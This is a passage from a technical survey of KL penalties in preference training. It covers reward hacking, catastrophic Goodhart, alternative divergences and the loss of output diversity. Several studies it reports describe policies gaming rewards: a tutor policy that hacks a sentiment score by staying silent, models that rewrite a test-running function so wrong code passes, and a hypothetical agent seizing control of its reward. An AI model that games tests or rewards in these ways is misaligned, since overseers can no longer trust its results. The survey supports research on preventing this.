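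The experiments support the claim that the penalty limits how far a policy moves from the reference model, and so gives some protection against outputs that the reference model would almost never produce. If the limit is set near the point where quality peaks, it prevents most of the later loss in quality. The experiments do not show that a penalized policy is better than an unpenalized one at the same distance. A developer therefore still needs an independent check of quality, such as fresh human ratings, to find where to set the limit.

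## Bad behaviour that a small KL divergence allows

A policy uses more of its KL budget to adopt a behaviour that is rarer under the reference model, but the amount grows only with the logarithm of the rarity. If the reference model produces a behaviour once in a thousand responses, a policy can produce it every time with a divergence of 6.9 nats. If the reference model produces it once in a billion responses, the divergence is 20.7 nats, only three times as much. A policy can therefore have a small divergence and still frequently do something that the reference model almost never does.

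### What a budget allows

Suppose the reference model gives a bad response with probability q and the policy gives one with probability p. Sorting all responses into "bad" and "other" discards information, so it can only lower the KL divergence between the two models. A policy with a budget of K nats must therefore satisfy

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[ (1 − p)/(1 − q) ] ≤ K.

The left side is never less than p log(1/q) − log 2, which gives a simpler limit:

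p ≤ (K + log 2) / log(1/q).

*On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification* (2023) applies the same two steps to a different problem, how reliably an algorithm can find the best of several options in a fixed number of trials. Solving the first inequality exactly gives these limits on p.

| Probability under the reference | Budget of 1 nat | Budget of 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
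| One in a million | 10% | 76% |
| One in a billion | 6% | 52% |
| One in a trillion | 4% | 39% |

These are worst cases, in which the policy uses its whole KL budget on one behaviour. Training pushes the policy towards that behaviour only if the proxy reward favours it, as it does when the behaviour exploits an error in the reward.

K is the total divergence over everything the policy writes in an episode, whether that is one response or a long conversation. A small average per token can add up to a large total. At 0.02 nats per token, the total is 10 nats for a 500-token response and 1,000 nats for an agent that writes 50,000 tokens.

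The divergence need not be spread evenly across a response, and one unlikely token can change everything after it. If a policy always opens with a token to which the reference gives a probability of 1 in 22,000, that token adds 10 nats. If the policy then continues exactly as the reference would after that opening, the remaining tokens add nothing.

### Rare outputs with enormous rewards

The proxy reward a policy can gain from rare outputs depends on how large the reward's errors can be. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as the sum of true quality and an error, and examine how quickly large values become rare under the reference model. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential in t, and *light-tailed* otherwise, like the normal distribution.

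They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policy has an average proxy reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The construction picks a high threshold t, raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t, and scales down all other responses slightly to make room. The average reward rises by about c or more, because a fraction c/t of responses now earn more than t. The divergence is roughly

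(c/t) · log(1/q),

where q is the original probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

Suppose that under the reference model the average reward is zero and the chance that a response's reward exceeds t is 1/t³. The reference model then exceeds a threshold of 1,000 once in a billion responses. A policy that exceeds it 1 percent of the time gains at least 10 points of average reward at a divergence of 0.15 nats. With a threshold of a million, the policy needs to exceed it only once in 100,000 responses for the same gain, and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. If the reward had a light tail, with a chance of e⁻ᵗ of exceeding t, the same 10 points at a threshold of 1,000 would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

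Almost all of this policy's responses are the same as the reference's, so true quality hardly changes, provided that true quality is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call the result "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Raising β does not help, because with a heavy-tailed reward the sum Z that normalizes the optimal policy π* is infinite for every β, so the penalized objective has no finite maximum.

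The conclusion can reverse when the error is light-tailed. If the error is also independent of true quality, and true quality is light-tailed but has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as β approaches zero. The formula for π* suggests why, since its factor exp(r/β) splits into one factor for quality and another for error. When quality and error are independent, the error factor doesn't affect the distribution of quality, so the policy selects for quality as strongly as it would with a perfect reward.

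### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama-7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal in two of the three cases. The results for Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, though one statistical check was consistent with a light tail.

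Sampling gives little information about the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own responses, and its log-likelihood under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that used this sequence 1 percent of the time would have a divergence of 13 nats and would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. With the same divergence, a policy could instead choose only from the top 1/600,000 of Llama's ordinary responses.

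These results suggest that catastrophic Goodhart is not a common problem with reward models of this kind. However, the search covered a tiny part of the space of possible texts, and a light-tailed reward is strong evidence of light-tailed error but does not prove it. The theorem also does not show that training would find one of these low-divergence policies, which are one family among many that earn a high proxy reward.

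The assumption that errors are independent of quality is less secure than the assumption that they have light tails. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample with light tails in which the error averages zero at every level of quality but is large for middling responses and absent for very good and very bad ones. The highest proxy scores then go to middling responses with lucky errors, so selecting strongly for proxy score brings no improvement. They suspect that a dependence like this explains the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured, since neither heavy tails nor independent light-tailed errors seem to account for it.

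Limiting the reward to a fixed range removes the heavy tail but may introduce a new error. If a large loss and a ruinous one both fall below the range, a trading agent would get the same reward for either and have no reason to prefer the smaller loss.

### What an imitator leaves possible

The arithmetic so far takes the reference model's probability for a bad behaviour as given. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask how low that probability can be. A base model imitates the people who wrote its training text. Even if those people would never do something, a finite sample of their behaviour cannot rule it out, so a model that imitates them carefully gives the act some probability.

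Training penalizes an imitator only lightly for giving probability to things people never do. Suppose a person never performs some act, and the model performs it one time in a thousand. This adds only 0.001 nats to the divergence from person to model. If the model then serves as the reference, a policy identical to it has zero divergence from the reference but infinite divergence from the person.

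Cohen and colleagues argue that this leftover probability is highest for simple behaviours. Their proof uses an idealized imitator, Solomonoff induction, which includes every computable hypothesis about the person and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a twin that makes the same predictions until an event that has never happened before, and then predicts that the person will pursue the reward. If the twin's program is 30 bits longer, it starts with about a billionth of the original's weight. Past data can't lower this ratio, because both have made the same predictions so far.

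When the event occurs, the imitator therefore assigns a probability of at least about one in a billion to switching to near-optimal pursuit of reward. A policy that makes the switch has a divergence of at most about 21 nats, however long it then continues. The theorem is that after any simple, unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward with a divergence limited by the length of a few short descriptions, mainly those of the event and the reward. This limit does not depend on how safely the people behaved. A policy can also match the imitator exactly until the event and use all of its allowed divergence afterwards.

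More training data helps because it leaves fewer simple events that have not yet happened, but the benefit grows extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

The danger also depends on the highest rewards coming from bad behaviour. They consider an agent that could get the most reward by taking control of the reward. Solomonoff induction cannot be computed, and a neural network need not distribute its leftover probability in the same way, so they ran an experiment to test whether part of the argument applies to an actual language model.

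### A teacher that says nothing

In the experiment, the open base model Mixtral-8x7B played a student in a written conversation, and a policy played the teacher. Mixtral was also the teacher's reference model. A classifier scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the teacher received the score as reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune. With a low coefficient, the reward outweighed the penalty once the teacher had found a good strategy, and with a higher one the teacher never began to improve. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a policy whose total KL divergence over an episode could not exceed a set budget, and gradually raised that budget to 10 or 20 nats during training.

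The teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to be silent too, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Short turns left room for more replies, which raised the total reward. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher also changed from double to single line spacing, which fitted still more replies into the episode. With 10 nats, it could not produce silence as reliably, but it used almost all of its budget to make silence more likely.

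Most of the divergence came from the first few empty turns. After those, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, much as GPT-2 predicted another repetition in Holtzman and colleagues' loops. The two parts of the KL penalty, log-likelihood and entropy, are both near zero for an established silence, so their sum is near zero too. The sum is also zero for a lively conversation that matches the reference, because its higher entropy offsets its lower log-likelihood. The penalty therefore no longer favours the conversation once the silence is established.

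Doubling the episode to 512 tokens while keeping the same total budget halved the average divergence per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although one would expect a lower average to mean behaviour closer to the reference.

Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts, asking which teacher was better and which was more complex or unpredictable.

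| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat policy | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat policy | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat policy against 20-nat policy | 10-nat policy, 82.3% | 10-nat policy, 85.7% |

The silence was a hack because it earned reward without making the student any happier, and it also made the conversation extremely dull. A small KL budget allowed both faults because a simple, repetitive pattern is unlikely to begin under the reference model but very likely to continue once it has begun.

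A KL limit of 10 nats allows any behaviour that the reference model produces at least once in 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the policy was further from human behaviour than from the reference model's imitation of it.

The experiment used one task, an older model and a weak judge, and the researchers discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because it had learned too little. The reference was a base model. Fine-tuning it on good demonstrations would probably make persistent silence less likely, so a policy would need a larger KL divergence to stay silent. The silence was simple, but not because high rewards generally require simple behaviour, so the experiment left that step of the theory untested.

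### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference model with a pessimistic imitator, based on earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of its hypotheses. The pessimistic one keeps only the most plausible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it.

Suppose two hypotheses about a teacher are equally plausible. Under one, the teacher answers 90 percent of the time and stays silent the other 10 percent. Under the other, the teacher always answers. Averaging the two would give silence a probability of 5 percent, but the pessimistic imitator gives it zero. The imitator answers 90 percent of the time and asks a person what to do the remaining 10 percent.

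If the true description of the person is among the retained hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a limit on its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the person. If that limit is finite, the policy can't do anything the person would never do.

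Requests for help become rare over time. The earlier work proved that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum over an infinite future. But nobody knows how to approximate this imitator with a practical amount of computation, because it has to track every plausible hypothesis. A small collection of models might stand in for the full set, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where a failure could be catastrophic, since the collection might omit the hypothesis that matters. People would also have to be available to answer requests, and a policy kept this close to human behaviour might never use superhuman abilities.

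### Penalizing large ratios more heavily

Another remedy is to keep the reference model but change the measure of distance. The KL penalty averages the logarithm of the ratio π/ρ over the policy's responses. The *chi-squared penalty* averages the ratio itself, apart from constants, so a response that the policy has made a million times more likely adds far more to it than to the KL penalty.

If the average ratio is at most C, a behaviour with probability q under the reference model has probability at most √(Cq) under the policy. For a behaviour that occurs once in a billion reference responses, a KL limit of 4.6 nats allows a policy to show it 25 percent of the time. Limiting the average ratio to 100, the value for a quantilizer with the same divergence, allows it at most about once in 3,200 responses.

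Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) show in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the average ratio, C, also bounds a reward model's error on a new policy's responses. If the root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses is ε, the average absolute error on the policy's responses is at most ε√C. With ε at 0.1 and C at 100, that is at most 1 point. A KL budget alone gives no similar guarantee, because a few responses with very large errors can dominate the average.

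Their penalty is the sum of the chi-squared and KL terms. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy makes any response at most about 1 + R/β times as likely as the reference model does, up to a constant factor. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, this limit is about 11, compared with 22,000 under the KL penalty alone.

The difference matters when the reward model was not trained on a response. Suppose the reference model gives a decent answer half the time and a bad answer once in 2,000. The reward model correctly scores the decent answer 0.5, but wrongly scores the bad one 1 and everything else 0. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy under the KL penalty gives the bad answer 96 percent of the time. Under the combined penalty, it gives the bad answer 0.5 percent of the time and nearly always gives the decent one.

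Huang and colleagues turned the combined penalty into χPO, a variant of DPO that replaces the log-ratio in the loss with the ratio plus its logarithm and limits extreme values. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4o to measure how often its summaries beat a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
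| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At each method's best setting, the win rates were within the margin of error. But a weak penalty or too much training did far less damage with χPO than with DPO. This is partly because χPO's penalty is stronger, since it stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did at the same β.

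Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, extend the idea to the heavy-tailed rewards for which the KL penalty fails. They use *Rényi divergences*, a family with an adjustable order. An order approaching 1 gives the KL divergence, order 2 gives the logarithm of the average ratio, and infinite order gives the logarithm of the largest ratio, which is the quantity a quantilizer limits. They prove that limiting a higher-order Rényi divergence keeps the expected reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails. In their experiments, higher orders also kept proxy and gold reward in closer agreement than the KL penalty. However, they created the heavy tails by altering the rewards, so the experiments do not show that ordinary reward models have them.

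A heavier penalty can also suppress rare good responses. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) compare two ways of choosing among sampled responses. One weights each response by the exponential of its reward, as the KL penalty implies. The other, more cautious, weights each response in proportion to its reward, as a chi-squared penalty does. In their analysis, the exponential weighting is better when high-scoring responses are rare, because the proportional weighting seldom selects them. The proportional weighting is better when many responses score near the maximum, because the reward model's errors then decide which one is chosen. They call the second case heavy-tailed, but their rewards have an upper limit, so catastrophic Goodhart in its strict form cannot occur. A method that estimated the tail for each prompt and adjusted its caution accordingly did better than fixed rules on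 mathematics, multiple-choice and preference tasks.

### Penalizing where actions lead

For an agent that acts over many steps, small changes in its actions can add up to a large change in the outcome. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example in which a policy chose insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient, and its proxy reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. By giving slightly less insulin at each step, the policy stayed close to the reference policy's actions while the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

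They therefore penalize divergence in the *occupancy measure*, the distribution of states, or of state-action pairs, that a policy visits over time. In the diabetes example, this measures the change in glucose levels directly. The action penalty they compare it with is averaged over steps, so it can be small even when the total divergence over an episode is large.

Their theory assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation r on the states and actions that the original policy visits. The improvement in true reward, in standard deviations, is then at least

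(1/r) · [ G − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) ],

where G is the gain in proxy reward, also in standard deviations, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. With r = 0.8, a gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, true reward rises by at least half a standard deviation. With a divergence of 4, the bound is negative and guarantees no improvement. They also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a guarantee of this kind.

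Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in several simulated environments, choosing the best coefficient for each. The table shows the true reward in three of them. Higher (less negative) values are better.

| Training | Glucose control (thousands) | Traffic control (thousands) | Pandemic response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 |
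| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −1.33 | −12.20 |
| KL penalty on states and actions | −48.9 | −1.25 | −11.73 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −47.6 | −1.15 | −11.17 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse seen without one, but for glucose and the pandemic, the penalty on actions produced essentially no improvement over the original policy. For glucose, penalizing occupancy instead of actions made a much larger difference than changing from KL to chi-squared, while for the pandemic the two changes helped about equally. Occupancy penalties are harder to use because a separate network has to estimate the divergence during training.

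For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. On such a task, the true reward was 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty, a difference within the variation between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction to matter more for language models that use tools or hold long conversations. Penalizing states still leaves the problem with heavy tails, because Kwa and colleagues' construction also works for a KL divergence between occupancy measures.

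### The cost of a tighter budget

Increasing β can suppress these failures, but it can also remove most of the benefit of training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports this result on programming tasks where the model could cheat by writing its own version of the function that ran the tests, so that a wrong solution passed. Without a penalty, the rate of cheating reached 49.8 percent in one condition. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the cheating, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's.

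The paper's method, PPR, suppressed the cheating and kept the gain in accuracy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also reports better results than a KL penalty. Its method steers training toward solutions where small changes to the model have little effect on the reward. In both cases, the KL penalty separated the hack from the skill poorly, because the policy has to move away from the reference to learn either.

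## How a preference for familiar text narrows trained models

The KL penalty is small for responses that the reference model already gives often, so it does little to stop a policy from becoming monotonous when the reward mistakenly favours ordinary, expected text.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human ratings contain an error they call *typicality bias*: when two responses are equally correct, raters tend to prefer the one to which a base model assigns a higher probability. They consider this bias a central cause of *mode collapse*, the concentration of a model's outputs on a few responses when many would be good.

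### Evidence for the bias

The hypothesis of a typicality bias comes from psychology. People come to like things they have met before (the mere-exposure effect), and they think events are more likely when examples come easily to mind (the availability heuristic). They also judge text that is easy to process to be truer and better, and are less critical of information that fits their expectations. These findings make the bias plausible, but they don't measure its size in ratings of model responses.

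To estimate it, Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log ρ(y | x) + ε(x),

where r_true is the response's real usefulness and ρ is a base model. The coefficient α is the weight that raters give to typicality, not the entropy weight for which Slocum and colleagues used the same letter. The noise term ε depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when someone compares two responses to the same prompt.

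They fitted this equation to 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. The researchers computed each response's average log-likelihood per token under a base model, then used logistic regression to predict which response in a pair had the higher helpfulness rating from the difference in this average. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. When they used all 28,283 pairs and added correctness as a second predictor, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

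One standard deviation of the difference is about 0.6 nats per token. By the Llama estimate, a response that is more typical by this amount has 1.42 times the odds of being rated more helpful, which raises its chance from 50 to 59 percent.

The regression has no term for clarity or length. Among equally correct responses, a clear, well-organized one may be both more probable and more helpful, in which case part of α reflects a sensible preference. Length could also distort the estimate, because later tokens in a long response tend to be easier to predict and raters often favour longer responses.

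In a second, broader but less controlled test, the researchers drew 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and counted how often a base model gave the preferred response the higher likelihood. The rate ranged from 51.6 to 61.7 percent across five base models, and the lowest figure is within sampling error of chance. The researchers did not match these pairs for correctness, and the labels in one dataset came from GPT-4 rather than from people. The association between preference and typicality seems widespread but modest.

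### How the bias sharpens the reference distribution

Typicality bias adds α to the weight of likelihood but not to that of entropy, so training in effect maximizes

E_π[r_true(y)] + (α + β) E_π[log ρ(y)] + β H(π).

The optimum follows from the formula π*(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β). With the biased reward in place of r, the exponential contains the factor exp(α log ρ(y)/β), which equals ρ(y) raised to the power α/β. Multiplying it by the ρ(y) already in the formula gives

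π*(y) ∝ ρ(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp( r_true(y)/β ).

An exponent above 1 sharpens the reference distribution, as it did in Slocum and colleagues' objective. The table continues the earlier example with four responses that all have the same true reward.

| Strength of the bias | Exponent | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.14 |
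| α = β | 2 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Same α, β halved | 3 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.57 |

The four responses are equally good, so the narrowing does not improve quality. It should be greatest for jokes, stories and other tasks with many answers of similar quality. When one answer is clearly better, the difference in r_true can outweigh the preference for familiar text.

Typicality bias also makes the relative odds of equally good responses depend on β. Weakening the penalty makes the output more typical, even though it loosens the tie to the reference model. As β approaches zero, the policy settles on whichever of these responses is most probable under that model. A very strong penalty brings the exponent back towards 1, but it also holds the policy back from better responses. Adding an entropy bonus with weight α would bring the exponent back to exactly 1 without strengthening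 the tie to the reference.

The estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 cannot be used directly in this formula, because it uses the log-likelihood of a whole response, which is a sum over tokens, while the regression used the average per token. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the exponent would be 6.7 and the first response would have 97 percent of the probability. But if raters' preferences depend on the average, the weight on the sum for a 200-token response is only 0.57/200, or about 0.003, and the exponent is 1.03.

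Even that small exponent can matter. Two 200-token responses that differ by one standard deviation in typicality differ by more than 120 nats in total, so the extra 0.03 in the exponent multiplies the odds in favor of the more typical one by about 33. The loss of variety depends on how much a model's own samples differ in average likelihood, which the HelpSteer regression does not measure.

The derivation also uses the same model, ρ, in both the reward and the penalty. In the reward, ρ represents what people find familiar, so a base model is the natural choice. In the penalty, ρ is usually a fine-tuned model. If the two differ, the optimum multiplies the fine-tuned model's probabilities by the base model's probabilities raised to the power α/β. The bias then favours text to which the base model assigns high probability, which may not be the fine-tuned model's most likely text.

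### Asking for a distribution instead of an answer

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that requires no training, called *verbalized sampling*. The user asks a model for several responses and a probability for each. In their example, a model told the same joke about coffee in response to five separate requests. When a single prompt asked for five jokes with their probabilities, the model produced five different ones. A user can get more unusual responses by asking only for those with a probability below some threshold, such as 0.10.

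To explain why this works, they consider a model so collapsed that it always gives its single most probable output. If asked for a joke, it always gives the same one. If asked for a list of jokes, it always gives the same list, and picking from that list at random gives every joke the same chance. If asked for jokes with their probabilities, it gives a distribution, which can be as uneven as the base model's. They prove that this output could reproduce the base model's distribution exactly if the stated probabilities are right.

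The proof doesn't establish whether the probabilities a real model gives are accurate, so the researchers tested a case they could check. When they asked directly for the name of a US state, the answer was California 95 percent of the time. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution over the states, the average distribution from ten trials had a KL divergence of only 0.12 nats from the states' frequencies in a large body of pretraining text.

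For creative writing, the researchers collected 30 responses to each of 100 prompts per task and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. Scores range from 0 to 100, with 0 meaning identical responses, and are averaged over several models.

| Task | One response per request | List of responses | Responses with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
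| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct requests, and an AI judge rated the quality as similar. Asking for a plain list of responses, without probabilities, achieved 59 to 89 percent of this gain, so most of it comes from requesting several responses at once. Asking for probabilities made more difference when people rated the diversity of stories. On a scale from 1 to 4, their ratings were 2.74 for direct requests, 2.76 for lists and 3.06 for verbalized sampling. Larger models gained more diversity than smaller ones, and some smaller models also lost quality.

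These gains show that trained models can still produce varied answers. They do not explain why the single answers were so predictable, because any training that narrows single answers but leaves the model's knowledge intact would allow the same gains.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, show how general this gap is. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. Asked to describe the distribution, it gave the correct figures. This was easy because the figures were in the prompt, but GPT-4o also did better at describing the results of opinion surveys, which were not in the prompt, than at answering the questions as 100 different people. The error, measured by total variation distance (0 for identical distributions, 1 for distributions with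 nothing in common), was 0.22 for the descriptions and 0.46 for the simulated people.

One of their comparisons involved Mistral 7B, which had no preference training; its instruction tuning is publicly described as supervised. Its error on simple sampling tasks rose from 0.20 before tuning to 0.45 after, an increase that biased preference ratings cannot explain.

### Base models against aligned ones

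If a preference for typical text sharpens a base model's distribution, the model's slight leanings should become strong ones. West and Potts (2025) observed this in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* when they asked several versions of Llama 3.1 for a random integer from 0 to 10. The base model answered 7 most often, but its answers were spread fairly evenly. The aligned versions, which had gone through instruction or preference training, were about ten or more times as far from an even spread. Meta's aligned version answered 7 most of the time.

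Raising the base model's probabilities to a power and renormalizing them can produce this pattern. Suppose a base model gives 7 a probability of 15 percent and each of the other ten numbers 8.5 percent. An exponent of 5 raises the probability of 7 to 63 percent. But the version of Llama trained only with supervised fine-tuning also overused 7, though less than the other versions, so preference training is not the only cause.

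Being predictable is a disadvantage in some games. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that had access to their probabilities for each move and countered the most likely one. A perfectly random player would break even. Among the 70-billion-parameter models, the base model's loss rate was 15 percentage points higher than its win rate. The gap was 21 points after supervised fine-tuning and 50 points for Meta's aligned model.

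They also held small poetry contests on four topics, with five poems from each of three models. Raters compared pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. They rated a base model poem the most original in all four contests, the most preferred in one and the most pleasant in none. Across the poems, preference had an average rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality.

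A reward model fitted to such preferences would not encourage originality. This is consistent with typicality bias, although a poem can be pleasant without being probable, and the contests involved only 720 comparisons.

### Which stage of training loses the variety

Different earlier studies blamed supervised fine-tuning, DPO or reward-based training for the loss of diversity. Public checkpoints from each stage now allow direct comparisons. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from Tulu 3, a model family built on Llama 3.1 70B. With direct requests, the score fell from 45.4 for the base model to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after DPO, so about 70 percent of the loss came before any preference training. With verbalized sampling, the score stayed near 30 at every stage. The score after DPO was 66.8 percent of the base model's with verbalized sampling and 23.8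 percent with direct requests.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured output diversity on 15 tasks for three versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. The Think version learned to reason from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. The Instruct version drew on a wider range of sources. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO. The table gives the share of the base model's semantic diversity that remained after each stage, with the Tulu results for comparison.

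| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 (poems only) | 46% | 24% | not given |
| Olmo 3 Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training and ended with similar diversity, but they lost it at different stages. Think lost nearly all of it in supervised fine-tuning, leaving little for DPO to remove. Instruct started fine-tuning from the already narrow Think model and regained a median of 40 percent of the lost diversity, probably because its examples were more varied. The data seem to matter at least as much as the training method, but the evidence is correlational because the two versions differ in more than the breadth of their examples.

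In a third family, OLMo-2, Jang and colleagues found that the average sampling error rose gradually, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. More training does not always raise the error. A version of Qwen2.5 pretrained on trillions of additional tokens, mostly code, had a slightly lower error than its base model (0.17 against 0.20), while the instruction-tuned version had an error of 0.54.

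Whether training appears to narrow a model also depends on how diversity is measured. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the variety of next-token predictions differently from the variety of whole outputs. In the Olmo stories, the Think model scored higher than the base model on a measure of varied wording (0.80 versus 0.23) but lower on semantic diversity (0.20 versus 0.54), meaning that it told much the same story in different words.

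Some of the lost variety consisted of bad outputs, since base models wander off topic and make mistakes. An AI judge preferred the stories of the fully trained Think and Instruct models to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. But a set of 16 stories from either trained model contained only about 2.6 effectively distinct ones, compared with 6.9 for the base model. RL-Zero kept nearly all the base model's variety in stories, but the judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time, as expected, since its training never rewarded story writing.

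*Chat templates*, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, may also reduce diversity. Karouzos and colleagues cite Yun and colleagues (2025), who found a loss of diversity from the templates themselves. But templates cannot explain what Jang and colleagues found when they kept the prompt fixed and added the weight changes from instruction tuning to a base model in small steps. Sampling error rose with the size of the change, and kept rising when they made the change 25 percent larger than in the original tuning.

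The reasoning format does not explain much of the loss of diversity either. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning first, accuracy fell on hard tasks, but diversity stayed low on nearly all tasks. It rose slightly on stories.

### Does a stronger penalty restore variety?

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts with KL coefficients (β) of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. Higher coefficients gave less varied summaries of the same post, and generally worse ones. This earlier finding on variety conflicts with the exponent 1 + α/β, which implies that raising β should make a policy more varied when typicality bias is present.

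This result is hard to reconcile with any account based on the optimal policy, with or without typicality bias. The reference here was a supervised fine-tuned model, and its output was more varied than that of the policy trained at a β of 0.05. A stronger penalty moves the optimum towards the reference, so diversity should have risen as β approached 1.0. The most likely explanation is that training did not reach the optimum, but Kirk and colleagues do not explain the result, and they tested different values of β on only one task. Developers may find that raising β does not restore variety, even where the formula implies it should.

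Their other results support the view that preference training narrows output. At the usual coefficient of 0.05, the trained policy's summaries of a given post were much less varied than the fine-tuned model's in wording and meaning, though not in how often they contradicted one another. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. Picking the best of 16 samples with the same reward model did not make summaries of different posts more alike in wording or meaning, so the reward model alone cannot explain this change. For general instructions, they saw no meaningful difference in diversity, possibly because their measures suit short texts.

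### Majority preferences

A policy can neglect unusual answers even when raters have no bias towards familiar text. Slocum and colleagues' example of raters split 80 to 20 showed how a small β magnifies a majority. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that without any penalty, the policy would give the majority's choice every time, even if raters were split 51 to 49.

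Xiao and colleagues object that the KL penalty passes on the reference model's bias even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly. If the reference model already produces the majority's choice 80 percent of the time and the minority's 20 percent, the optimal policy produces the majority's choice 81 percent of the time even at β = 1, although only 51 percent of raters prefer it. They call the extreme case, in which the minority's choice almost disappears, *preference collapse*.

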